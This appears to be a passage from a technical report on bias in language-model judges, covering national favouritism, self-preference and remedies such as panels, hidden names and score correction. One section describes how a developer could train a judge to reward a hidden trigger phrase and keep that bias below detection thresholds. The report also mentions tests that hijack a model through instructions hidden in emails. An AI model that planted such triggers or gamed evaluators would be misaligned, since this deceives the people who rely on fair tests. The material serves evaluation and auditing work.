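In the simplest model, a judge's score is the sum of the judge's leniency, the candidate's quality and a bonus, ν, for candidates from the judge's own country. Take one judge and one candidate from each country, all four from different developers. Then:

2ν = (American judge's score for the American candidate − its score for the Chinese one) − (Chinese judge's score for the American candidate − its score for the Chinese one)

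Suppose the American judge gives the American model 80 and the Chinese model 76, while the Chinese judge gives them 74 and 72. Both judges prefer the American model, by 4 points and 2 points, so ν is half the difference, or 1. Leniency cancels because each bracket contains only one judge's scores, and quality cancels because both judges grade the same candidates. If only one judge is biased, ν is half of that judge's bonus.

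Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) come close to this design in *Poli-Bias*. They gave seven open models pairs of hypothetical war scenarios that differed only in which country played which role. In one version, Russian forces bomb an apartment building and kill 106 Ukrainian civilians. In the other, Ukrainian forces kill 106 Russians. A judge read the model's two answers and rated from 0 to 15 how unequally they treated the two countries. Claude Opus 4.5 judged all the pairs, and then GLM-4.7, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, judged them again. Neither judge was from the same model family as any of the seven models.

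Two long answers always differ a little, so the researchers also used invented countries and pairs with no recent conflict, such as France and Germany, as controls. The table shows how much higher each model scored on countries in conflict or tension than on these controls. A higher figure means less even-handed treatment.

| Candidate | Country | Claude Opus 4.5 as judge | GLM-4.7 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
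| Gemma 4 31B | US | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| GPT-oss-120B | US | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| GPT-oss-20B | US | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | France | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | China | 1.32 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | China | 1.73 | 1.59 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | China | 2.12 | 2.17 |

The Chinese judge also found the Chinese models the least even-handed. When the published figures are averaged by country, the Chinese models score 1.09 points worse than the American ones with Claude as judge and 0.98 points worse with GLM. By the formula above, ν is about 0.05 points on a 15-point scale, and most of that comes from one candidate, MiniMax-M2.7. GLM found 1.5 to 2.2 points more inequality than Claude did in every model's answers, mainly because GLM is a stricter judge.

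### The HealthBench matrix by country

Pombal and colleagues' matrix for medical answers allows a similar check on a less political task. Each figure in it shows how far a judge over- or underrated a candidate, relative to a panel of five judges and to the judge's own average. Pombal and colleagues did not sort the results by country, so the averages below are new calculations from their figures. For each American candidate, the averages compare the American judges from other developers with the three judges from Alibaba's Qwen family.

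| American candidate | Unrelated American judges | Qwen judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −4.8 | −4.7 | −0.1 |
| GPT-oss-120B | −1.6 | −3.1 | +1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.3 | 3.7 | −1.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.0 | 3.8 | −1.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −1.0 | −1.3 | +0.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.8 | −1.0 | +0.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.3 | 2.8 | −2.5 |
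| Average | −0.4 | 0.1 | −0.5 |

(The differences come from unrounded figures.) The last column is negative for six of the nine candidates, whereas it would be mostly positive if American judges favoured American models. The scores for Qwen's own models show no national favouritism either. The American judges gave the three Qwen candidates an average of −0.4, and the Qwen judges gave them −0.6, excluding each judge's score for itself.

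A judge's accuracy seems to matter much more than its country. Qwen 3 4B and Gemma 3 12B each agreed with the panel on 77% of verdicts, and their figures for each of the 12 candidates differ by at most 1.9 points. American judges differ far more from one another. Their figures for GPT-5 range from −12.5 (Gemma 3 4B) to 1.9 (Claude Sonnet 4.5), even excluding GPT-5's figure of 4.6 for itself. Less accurate judges tend to overrate weak candidates and underrate strong ones, which probably explains why the Qwen judges overrated Llama and the smallest Gemma model.

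The calculation has two main weaknesses. Qwen is the only Chinese family in the matrix, so a peculiarity of Qwen could hide a national effect. Its largest model, Qwen 3 235B, is also on the panel and agreed with it 94% of the time, which keeps that judge's figures close to zero. Without that judge, the Qwen average for GPT-5 drops from −4.7 to −6.9, which would look like a bias against an American model. But the average for Llama 4 Maverick, also American, rises from 3.7 to 5.2, and the average for all nine American candidates hardly changes, from 0.1 to 0.2.

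Four of the five panel members are American, so the panel may overrate American candidates. That would lower every judge's figure for an overrated candidate by the same amount, leaving the gap between American and Qwen judges unchanged.

### Matters of opinion and taste

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, tested a looser kind of judging, in which models rated how far they agreed with statements. OpenAI's o3-mini, xAI's Grok 2, DeepSeek Reasoner and a model from France's Mistral wrote 4,800 statements on 24 contested topics, such as lockdowns and the war in Ukraine. Each model then rated every statement under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. The researchers hid the source in one condition and named one, often falsely, in the other nine.

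When the source was hidden, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of judge and author. The exceptions on particular topics didn't match the models' countries of origin. On the structure of healthcare systems, for instance, o3-mini agreed 95% with its own statements and 88.5% with those of Grok, another American model. DeepSeek had a similar gap, agreeing 91.3% with its own statements and 86% with Grok's. Grok agreed more with DeepSeek's statements (94.4%) than with its own (89.8%).

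A judge could also share its country's tastes without favouring its country's models. In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked three American and three Chinese models to rate 626 generated images of food, clothing and buildings, and compared the ratings with those of American and Chinese people. They measured fit by average error and, after adjusting for the image and the prompt, found that a judge's origin shifted the fit towards its own country's raters by about 0.10 points on a five-point scale. The effect was not significant when they used correlations instead.

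That small shift doesn't show that each group of judges agreed more with raters from its own country. On images of Chinese subjects, the American judges' scores differed from the Chinese raters' scores by 1.00 point on average and from the American raters' scores by 1.74. The models rarely gave low ratings, and the Chinese raters rated those images more generously than the American raters did. One American model generated all the pictures, so the experiment can't show whether a judge would favour a picture from its own country's model.

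### When the judge sees a name

A judge that knows who wrote an answer could also act on the author's reputation. A small experiment from 2026 isolated this effect by changing only the author's name. Three open models reviewed 63 Python programs, each in a correct version and a version with one bug. They could either merge the code or send it for testing. The prompt named a language model as the author and gave the time lost as three minutes for testing and two hours for merging a bug.

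The table shows, in percentage points, how much more likely each reviewer was to merge code under an American model's name than under a Chinese model's. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Reviewer | English instructions | Polish instructions | Chinese instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B (China) | +2.7 (2.3 to 3.1) | −1.2 (−1.5 to −0.8) | −3.9 (−4.7 to −3.2) |
| Gemma 4 31B (US) | −2.2 (−4.4 to −0.5) | +0.9 (−0.3 to 2.3) | −1.0 (−2.2 to 0.1) |
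| GPT-oss-120B (US) | +0.6 (−1.7 to 2.9) | +0.4 (0.1 to 0.7) | +0.7 (−0.2 to 1.6) |

With English instructions, no reviewer clearly favoured its own country. Qwen preferred American names and Gemma preferred Chinese ones. Qwen did favour Chinese names when the instructions were in Chinese, a small but real exception to the overall result. This exception may be fragile, because the gap between Qwen's Polish and Chinese results reversed when the author's name appeared in a sentence instead of on a separate line.

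Developers' names had much larger effects than countries. With English instructions, naming Claude Opus 4.6 as the author made Qwen 18.9 points more likely to merge the code than naming no author, while Qwen trusted its own family less than other models it recognised. GPT-oss-120B was most lenient with OpenAI names and strictest with Google's Gemma, whose name changed 34 of the judge's 126 decisions from merging to testing. National favouritism can't explain a preference for OpenAI over Google, since both are American.

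The experiment has several limits. All three reviewers were open models with their reasoning turned off, and none was recent enough to recognise the newest names. One model wrote all the programs, and a person checked only ten of them. The confidence intervals cover variation between programs but not between prompt wordings, which evidently matter.

Germani and Spitale found stronger effects when they attributed a statement to a person of a given nationality. All four judges agreed less with statements labelled as coming from "a person from China" than when the source was hidden. DeepSeek's agreement fell most, by 6.2 points on average and by 24.4 points on international relations. On that subject, agreement fell by 14.2 points for Grok, 2.6 for o3-mini and 4.5 for Mistral, though Mistral's drop was not statistically significant.

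The label seems to have changed the standard that DeepSeek applied, at least on this subject, rather than revealing a bias against Chinese authors. DeepSeek's agreement with a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence was 85% when the label was "a person" and 0% when it was "a person from China". It explained that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. Its agreement with a pro-independence statement also fell, from 50% to 0%, when the researchers told DeepSeek that it had written the statement itself. How a judge treats a Chinese person's opinion is weak evidence of how it would treat a Chinese model's program.

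### Training on the other country's models

Shared training data makes national favouritism less likely. American and Chinese developers use much of the same public text, and some may also train on the output of foreign models. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models. This is a competitor's allegation, and it doesn't show how much of DeepSeek's training data came from that source.

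A judge could favour a rival state's model if that model was trained on the judge's output. Suppose OpenAI's model judges Claude against a Chinese model that learned from OpenAI's output. The judge has no family tie to Claude, and preference leakage would lead it to favour the Chinese model. The effect would probably be smaller than in the experiments by Li and colleagues, whose student models had no other chat training.

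If a Chinese developer trained its judge on the output of American models, the judge might score American answers higher because they are familiar. Li and colleagues did not test judges trained on a candidate's output, so this remains a prediction from the familiarity explanation.

Other experiments suggest that shared training can matter more than a shared country. Chen, Wang and colleagues reduced the measured self-preference of a Llama and a Qwen model by training both on the same conversations. Koyama and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an American model, and DeepSeek-VL2, a Chinese one, favoured each other. National favouritism would not explain this, but nobody has shown that common training data caused it.

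Models' survey answers also differ less by country of origin than one might expect. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave ten Chinese and ten American models two questionnaires about moral values. One covers how well statements about things like loyalty and fairness describe the respondent, and the other covers whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia are justifiable. They compared the models' answers with those of thousands of people in both countries.

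All the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the questionnaire about justifiable acts, the Chinese models leaned slightly less towards American answers, but the difference was only a tenth as large as the overall lean. On the other questionnaire, the researchers found no sign that a model's country mattered. Asking in Chinese, or telling a model it was Chinese, had little effect.

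These results concern values, so they can't show whether Chinese and American models write alike or make the same programming mistakes. Goel and colleagues provide the best evidence on mistakes. They found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even across developers, but they did not compare countries. A shared country is therefore an unreliable sign that two models will resemble each other on technical questions.

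### Political questions

Politics is the main exception. In *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked five Chinese models, five American models and one European model to agree or disagree with statements on seven subjects that divide the US and China. They also included the reverse of each statement, so a model that agreed with everything would score zero. On a scale from −2 (most pro-China) to 2 (most pro-US), the Chinese models averaged −0.75 and the American ones 0.12.

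The gap depends heavily on the subject:

| Subject | Gap between American and Chinese models |
|---|---|
| Dominance of the dollar | 0.14 |
| Trade and tariffs | 0.38 |
| Technology and semiconductors | 0.84 |
| Belt and Road, China's foreign infrastructure programme | 0.95 |
| South China Sea | 1.08 |
| Xinjiang | 1.18 |
| Taiwan | 1.50 |

On the dollar, both groups leaned towards China by about one point. The American models also varied considerably. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite leaned slightly towards China overall, although that result could be due to chance.

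The language of the question mattered about as much as the model's origin. All 11 models gave more pro-China answers in Mandarin than in English, by an average of 0.84 points, while Portuguese shifted their answers by only 0.12. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, found a similar pattern when four models wrote letters, reports and other texts about 60 political issues. On issues concerning China, DeepSeek-V3 wrote entirely favourable texts 10.9% of the time in English and 30.2% in Chinese. GPT-4o-mini's share also rose, from 6.0% to 22.1%.

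A model can favour its own country and still rate a foreign leader above the domestic one. In *Do language models favor their home countries?* (Chang, Weener and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than three Western models did, but it consistently rated the French president, Emmanuel Macron, above Xi.

Whether these leanings affect a judge's scores depends on its task. They clearly can if the judge has to say whether it agrees with an answer. When Germani and Spitale hid the sources of statements about Taiwan's sovereignty, DeepSeek agreed 91.7% with its own statements and 56.3% with Grok's. It agreed 82.9% with those of o3-mini, which is also American, so the low figure for Grok probably reflects what Grok wrote. A candidate from the rival state could still lose many points, because its views are more likely to differ from the judge's.

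A judge's own views matter much less when it only has to identify which side an answer takes. Guey and colleagues needed a judge for 1,505 replies that didn't fit the multiple-choice format. They used GPT-4o-mini, the most pro-American of their 11 models, then repeated the grading with a Chinese model. The two judges gave exactly the same score 97.9% of the time, and their average scores differed by 0.027 points on a scale four points wide. Agreement doesn't prove both were right. On 150 replies chosen to be difficult, GPT-4o-mini matched a human's labels 82.7% of the time, but it put the reply on the wrong side only 4.7% of the time.

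Rating even-handedness falls in between. Abboud and colleagues repeated part of their test with the countries' names hidden from the judge. Claude's scores for how unequally a model had treated two countries hardly changed, but its judgments of which country came out better changed more. Claude judged that 79% of the lopsided answers involving the US favoured the US when the names were visible, and 54% when they were hidden. They note that this could reflect either Claude's prior views or legitimate knowledge that helped it to read the answers. Either way, a judge's view of which country an answer favours is harder to trust than its score for the size of the imbalance.

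### Tests by governments

The US government already tests Chinese models. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, compared DeepSeek's models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. NIST announced the results with a statement from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that "American AI dominates". The US government had a stake in the outcome, which makes the details of the grading important, though it doesn't mean that the grading was unfair.

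Some of the results required political judgment. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), the DeepSeek models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers to politically sensitive questions as the American models did. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party talking points in 5% of English answers and 12% of Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models.

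A person or model had to decide whether each answer matched a talking point, and these percentages don't show who or what did. Errors in those decisions would matter more for the English result. If a judge wrongly flagged 2% of DeepSeek's answers and none of the American models', that would account for most of the gap between DeepSeek's 5% and the American models' 2% to 3% in English, but only a small part of the 12% in Chinese.

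Even a perfect judge can't make up for a one-sided choice of questions. A benchmark of Chinese government talking points measures agreement only with that government's narratives. A Chinese tester could write a similar benchmark of American talking points and find that American models do worse.

The language of the test can also change the result a great deal. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. (CAISI used a larger set of questions for this test, so these figures aren't comparable with those for DeepSeek.)

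Judge bias is less of a concern in CAISI's technical tests because a program can usually check the answers. In its own report, DeepSeek presents its V4 model as competitive with leading American models. CAISI found weaker results on some tests that the report doesn't include, among them the ARC-AGI-2 reasoning puzzles, a private software engineering test and a set of hacking challenges. The disagreement therefore probably comes from the choice of tests. CAISI had fixed its list of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick them based on their results.

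CAISI also tested whether attackers could hijack GLM-5.2, a model from Z.ai, by hiding instructions in emails, calendar events and documents. It counted how often the model carried out the attacker's task. A tester can often check this from a record of the model's actions, with little need for a judge.

### A judge tuned to favour one side

All the evidence against national favouritism comes from judges that nobody is known to have built to favour a state's models. Their biases are side effects of ordinary training, and averaging over these judges estimates the typical size of those side effects. The average can't be used to estimate the bias of a judge whose developer wanted it to favour one side, and testing more ordinary models would only make the average more precise. A developer who wants a biased judge can choose how large the bias is and when it appears, so the chance of encountering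 such a judge depends on the developer's motives and access.

There appears to be no published case of a developer tuning a judge to favour one country's models, but the techniques exist. Panickssery and colleagues strengthened self-preference in two models by training them on examples from only 500 articles, although self-preference was not the direct aim of the training.

Developers already tune models to behave differently on particular subjects. Haslett and colleagues note that China requires developers to build socialist values into their models. When Chang and colleagues asked DeepSeek to rate Xi, its reasoning often mentioned avoiding sensitive topics such as Taiwan and Xinjiang, but its final answers didn't. These rules concern political content, and following them doesn't imply bias in grading. However, DeepSeek's behaviour shows that a model can follow special rules on one subject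 without mentioning them in its answer.

Even if the models' names were hidden, a developer could train a judge to favour the developer's own model. The judge could respond to traces in the text, like those Li and colleagues' classifier used to identify a model's teacher, or to a phrase or layout that the developer's model always uses.

Suppose the chosen feature appears in 1 of every 200 ordinary answers. If the other state checks the judge on 300 ordinary answers, there is a 22% chance that none of them contains the feature. If one or two do, the judge's odd verdicts on them will look like normal mistakes. In the real test, the favoured candidate could include the feature in every answer.

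A small, constant bias is also hard to detect. Suppose each candidate gets half the questions wrong, and the judge passes 9% of one side's wrong answers and 5% of the other's, which gives the favoured side a 2-point advantage. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in pass rates at the 5% significance level, the other state would need to check about 630 wrong answers from each side against an oracle. On open-ended questions, where there is no oracle, the judge's developer could defend each favourable verdict as a reasonable difference of opinion.

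A state's developers could also tune the candidate model without changing the judge. If they have unlimited access to the judge, they can train the candidate on the judge's answers, or try many styles and keep the one that scores best. The judge would then favour that candidate, but inspectors would find nothing wrong with the judge's training.

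## What reduces or corrects the biases

Some remedies change what the judge is given or asked to do, for example by hiding the candidates' names or asking for written reasoning. Others combine the judge's verdicts with those of other judges, or correct the scores afterwards. Most address only one bias, so a careful test needs several remedies.

### Hiding names and swapping answers

Hiding the names stops a judge from acting on a developer's reputation, but the judge can still identify the author from the text. Pombal and colleagues showed nine open judges answers without names and asked whether they had written each one. Among a judge's own programs on LiveCodeBench, the false-pass ratio was 1.88 for those it recognised and 0.72 for those it didn't. This is consistent with judges responding to traces of their own style. But a judge may also say it wrote whichever programs look correct to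 it, and it would pass those whoever wrote them.

Showing a judge the models' real names doesn't always increase its self-preference. According to *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Koo and colleagues (2024) found that large models favoured their own answers less when they saw the names, while small models favoured theirs more. Hiding the names is still safer, since nobody can predict the effect on a new judge.

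Paraphrasing goes further because it also hides some of the style. Mahbub and Feng (2025) tried synonyms and paraphrases on QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test. Roytburg and colleagues later applied their swap-in control to three judges on the same test. The judges voted for their own wrong answers 30% to 35% of the time, but two voted for other models' wrong answers more often, by 6.5 and 7.6 percentage points, so those two had no self-preference for paraphrasing to remove. Only Llama 4 Scout favoured its own wrong answers, by 6.5 points.

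Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts reduces position bias, but it requires twice as many judgments and produces many ties or near-ties. In the four-family experiment by Awuni and colleagues, neither answer received a full point in 62.3% of the averaged verdicts. Swapping the order does not reduce family preference, and the 6.7 points of it that they measured remained after averaging.

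### Written reasoning before the verdict

Researchers disagree about whether a judge becomes fairer when it reasons in writing before it decides. Chen, Wei and colleagues report a clear benefit. They had five Llama and Qwen judges compare answers twice, once giving only a verdict and once reasoning first, usually for 100 to 240 tokens on mathematics problems. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same five judges and applied their control. The table averages the published figures over the five judges. The harmful rate is how often a judge picks its own answer when only the rival's is right. The excess is how much more often it votes for its own wrong answers than for other models' wrong answers.

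| Task | Harmful rate, verdict only | Harmful rate, with reasoning | Excess, verdict only | Excess, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 50% | 29% | 2.1 points | 8.5 points |
| MMLU | 66% | 54% | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| MBPP+ | 52% | 32% | 4.8 | 2.1 |

The harmful rate fell on all three tasks, but by very different amounts. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B's rate dropped from 57% to 19%, while on MMLU, Llama 3.3 70B's dropped only from 73% to 69%. Chen, Wei and colleagues also tested models trained to reason at length, which had even lower rates (22%, 49% and 11%). But these were different models, each judging its own answers, so longer reasoning may not explain the lower rates.

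Roytburg and colleagues call the benefit of reasoning inconsistent, pointing to increases among the Qwen judges and on MMLU. On MATH500, the increase is large for one Qwen judge, Qwen2.5-14B, whose excess rose from −2.8 to 18.4 points. The increase on MMLU appears only in the raw votes. With the control applied, the excess fell for all five judges on MMLU and in 11 of the 15 combinations of judge and task overall. Outside mathematics, their data are therefore more favorable to reasoning than their summary is. The comparison is loose, however, because the runs with reasoning covered many more cases (122 instead of 28 for Qwen2.5-14B on MATH500).

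Pombal and colleagues found no evidence that more reasoning effort reduced self-preference on IFEval. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio rose as its accuracy improved, with nearly all of the rise coming between the default setting and the lowest level of effort, where the ratio was already 1.56. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 1.47 and 1.71 at every setting, but its confidence intervals are so wide (0.57 to 2.82 at high effort) that the experiment could easily have missed a moderate change in either direction.

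The three studies measure different things, so all could be right. Suppose a judge passes 20% of its own wrong answers and 20% of other models', and that reasoning cuts these rates to 8% and 5%. The judge now makes far fewer harmful choices, which is what Chen, Wei and colleagues count. But the gap between the two rates has grown from zero to 3 points, and their ratio from 1 to 1.6. Asking a judge to reason is worthwhile because it usually makes the judge more accurate, but the remaining mistakes may still favor its own answers.

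### Panels of judges

A panel limits the effect of any one judge's bias. Pombal and colleagues took the majority vote of five judges from different developers. The table shows the results on LiveCodeBench. The panel's ratio is the rate at which it wrongly passed a model's failing programs, divided by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models.

| Judge | Its ratio for its own programs | The panel's ratio for the same programs |
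|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.2 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The panel helped most where self-preference was worst, but it still passed GPT-5's failing programs about four times as often as those of unrelated models. A majority needs three of the five judges, so even with GPT-5's own vote, at least two judges from other developers must have made the same mistake each time. This suggests that GPT-5's errors are unusually hard to spot. Gemma's errors seem easy to spot, so the panel's ratio for its programs is well below 1. On IFEval, the panel lowered GPT-5's ratio from 1.47 to 1.10 and Qwen's from 1.30 to 1.19, but none of the changes there was statistically significant.

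Judges that make the same mistakes add little to one another. If *n* judges have equally large errors and every pair has an error correlation of ρ, their average is only as reliable as that of

effective judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.44 are worth about two. At that correlation, even an unlimited number would be worth only 1/0.44, or 2.3. The title of Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), which Awuni and colleagues cite on correlated errors, describes a loss of this size.

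Pombal and colleagues' data allow a rough estimate of how many independent judges their panel of five is worth. They looked at criteria that all 12 candidates had failed, where the right verdict is always "fail" and judges can agree on a pass only by making the same mistake. Agreement among the judges (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.31 on IFEval and 0.15 on LiveCodeBench. If these figures are treated as correlations, the panel is worth about 2.2 independent judges on IFEval and 3.1 on LiveCodeBench. The IFEval estimate is based on only 60 gradings.

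It is less clear which judges a panel should include. Pombal and colleagues' regression over 2,497 possible panels doesn't support their claim that accurate judges, and to a lesser extent judges from varied families, make a panel less biased. It predicts the average of the members' individual ratios, not the ratio of the panel's joint verdict, and the published coefficients link more accurate members to *higher* self-preference. On LiveCodeBench, much of that link probably comes from GPT-5, which is the most accurate judge and has by far the highest ratio.

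Dropping criteria on which judges disagree also lowered self-preference. But these are often the hardest criteria, so a test without them may no longer separate two strong candidates.

Awuni and colleagues measured how much a panel's membership affects its outcomes. They compared other panels with a balanced one that had one judge from each of the four families. Using a panel in which one judge shared a family with one candidate changed 18.5% of the outcomes (95% confidence interval 16.4% to 20.8%). Removing one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4%. The 18.5% figure doesn't separate changes that helped the related candidate from changes that hurt it, so the share due to favouritism could be much smaller.

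### Methods designed to remove self-preference

Yang and colleagues changed only the prompt, asking judges to compare the two answers on one quality at a time instead of choosing the better answer overall. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. A cut of that size would take LongCat-Flash-Chat, their most biased example above, from 30.7 points over its baseline to about 21. They report that the method works among judges with high bias. Some of the improvement may be chance, since judges picked for an extreme result tend to come out closer to average when measured again. But in the medical experiment in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, scoring separate qualities first made hardly any difference.

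Zhang and colleagues' method, UDA, adjusts judges' verdicts. It builds on Elo ratings, the chess system in which a win moves points from the loser to the winner, with more points moving if the win was unexpected. A small neural network decides how many points each verdict moves and can make the verdict itself less decisive. The network's inputs describe the two answers and how closely each resembles the answer the judge would have given. The researchers trained the network without human labels to bring each judge's ratings closer to the average of ten judges.

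They then tested it on 100 new prompts for which people had compared the answers:

| Method | Spread between judges (rating points) | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Elo, one judge | 194 | 0.65 |
| UDA, one judge | 71 | 0.81 |
| UDA without information on the judge's own answer | 66 | 0.51 |
| Average of all ten judges | – | 0.89 |

UDA improved the typical judge a good deal, but averaging the ten judges did better. UDA's advantage is that, once trained, it needs the verdicts of only one judge. In the third row, where the method had no information on the judge's own answer, the judges agreed with one another even more, but their ratings moved further from people's. Any method that rewards agreement carries this risk. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that if most of the judges share a bias, training towards their average will reinforce it.

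The correlations come from only ten candidates, so they are imprecise. Zhang and colleagues worked at Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, which had a stake in this test because three of the ten candidates were its GLM models. The company's annotators also supplied the human labels. The researchers who devised the two methods also reported their gains.

Roytburg and colleagues raise the more general problem that a method aimed at raw self-preference may target the wrong judges. On the MBPP+ programming tasks, Qwen2.5-72B had one of the lowest raw rates of voting for its own wrong answers (26%), so a developer going by raw rates would have left it uncorrected, even though it had the largest excess of any judge (10.3 points).

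### One judge from each side

Two rival states might each supply a judge, have both judges grade both candidates and average the scores. Leniency then cancels, but favouritism cancels only if it is equally strong on both sides. If A's judge adds *a* points to candidate A and B's judge adds *b* points to candidate B, then

average lead of A = true lead of A + (a − b) ÷ 2

Suppose A truly deserves 70 and B deserves 71.

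| | Score for A | Score for B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal favour** | | | |
| A's judge adds 4 to A | 74 | 71 | A by 3 |
| B's judge adds 4 to B | 70 | 75 | B by 5 |
| Average | 72 | 73 | B by 1 (correct) |
| **Unequal favour** | | | |
| A's judge adds 6 to A | 76 | 71 | A by 5 |
| B's judge adds 1 to B | 70 | 72 | B by 2 |
| Average | 73 | 71.5 | A by 1.5 (wrong) |

Comparing the two judges doesn't show which case applies, because they disagree about the gap by similar amounts, 8 points in the first case and 7 in the second. The disagreement equals *a* + *b*, but the error in the average depends on *a* − *b*, and only an oracle can separate the two. Real biases are unlikely to match. In the four-family experiment, family preference was 7.6 points for Qwen and 3.4 for Llama, so averaging those two judges would leave roughly 2 points in Qwen's favour.

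Averaging also rewards cheating. If a state biases its judge by one point towards its own candidate, that candidate's average rises by half a point, so a state that supplies an unbiased judge puts its candidate at a disadvantage.

It would be better to keep only the verdicts on which both judges agree and have people settle the rest. Suppose B's judge passes 5% of A's wrong answers. Even if A's judge passed all of them, only that 5% would get through, and people would review the others. A biased judge would therefore mostly create extra work for the reviewers. That work is manageable when answers are short. On the literacy benchmark by Lelièvre and colleagues, the judges disagreed on fewer than one answer in ten. The share of disputed answers could be far larger for essays or long programs. Mistakes that both judges make would still go unnoticed.

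### Correcting the scores

If an oracle can mark a sample of the answers, it is possible to estimate a judge's error rates and remove their effect from the scores. The sample has to supply two rates. One is the false-pass rate, and the other is the true-pass rate, the share of right answers that the judge passes. Rearranging the earlier formula for a candidate's measured score then gives

true score = (measured score − false-pass rate) ÷ (true-pass rate − false-pass rate)

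Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

In the earlier example of a judge grading its own answers and a rival's, both models were right 60% of the time. The judge passed 98% of each model's correct answers, but it passed 8% of its own wrong answers and 5% of the rival's.

| | Rival | Judge's own model |
|---|---|---|
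| Measured score | 60.8% | 62.0% |
| Corrected with each candidate's own false-pass rate | (60.8 − 5) ÷ (98 − 5) = 60.0% | (62.0 − 8) ÷ (98 − 8) = 60.0% |
| Corrected with a pooled rate of 6.5% | (60.8 − 6.5) ÷ (98 − 6.5) = 59.3% | (62.0 − 6.5) ÷ (98 − 6.5) = 60.7% |

The correction works only with separate rates for each candidate. Using a pooled rate corrects for favouritism as if it were leniency towards both candidates, which in this case slightly widens the false gap, from 1.2 to 1.3 points. A tester who corrects both scores using the judge's overall accuracy would therefore report a biased result that appears to have been corrected.

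The true-pass rate should be estimated just as carefully. In this example, a one-point error in the false-pass rate changes the corrected score by about 0.4 points, while the same error in the true-pass rate changes it by almost 0.7, because there are more right answers than wrong ones.

The same formula works for direct comparisons. The true score becomes the share of pairs in which a candidate's answer is better, and the two rates are how often the judge picks that answer when it is better and when it is worse. In the earlier example, the judge picked its own answer in 74% of comparisons, choosing it 90% of the time when it was better and 50% when it was worse. The correction gives (74 − 50) ÷ (90 − 50) = 60%, the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer was better.

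A weak judge's scores are hard to correct. If a judge passes 70% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, the correction formula divides by the difference, 0.2, which multiplies any error in the measured score by five.

### How many answers the oracle has to mark

Telling a 5% false-pass rate from an 8% one takes a large sample. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of wrong answers needed from each candidate is roughly

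(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 1,060

If each candidate gets 40% of questions wrong, the oracle has to mark about 2,650 answers from each to find about 1,060 wrong ones. With only 300 wrong answers from each, the chance of detecting the difference is about one in three. Larger differences require far fewer wrong answers, about 430 from each candidate to tell 5% from 10% and about 70 to tell 5% from 20%. A few dozen would be enough to detect a bias like GPT-5's on LiveCodeBench, where the rates were 38% and 1.9%.

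Uncertainty in the rates makes the corrected scores uncertain too. Suppose the oracle marks 1,000 answers from each candidate, and the judge grades a much larger number. In the running example, the corrected gap between the two models would have a margin of error of about 1.8 points, which is larger than the 1.2-point false gap the correction is meant to remove. Comparing the two marked samples directly, without the judge, would still be much worse, with a margin of about 4.3 points.

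The sample also has to come from the real test. False-pass rates depend on how hard a candidate's mistakes are to spot, so rates measured on easier questions won't apply. Testers should draw the sample at random after both candidates have submitted their answers. If a candidate's answers contain a hidden phrase that the judge has been trained to reward, the phrase will then appear about as often in the sample as in the full test, and the extra passes will raise that candidate's measured false-pass rate.

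When the oracle is people, their mistakes distort the correction. Suppose the judge's real false-pass rate is 5%, but 5% of the answers that people mark as wrong are actually right. The judge passes nearly all of those, so its false-pass rate appears to be almost 10%. If people make this mistake more often with one candidate's answers, because its style or language is less familiar to them, the correction will itself favour one candidate.
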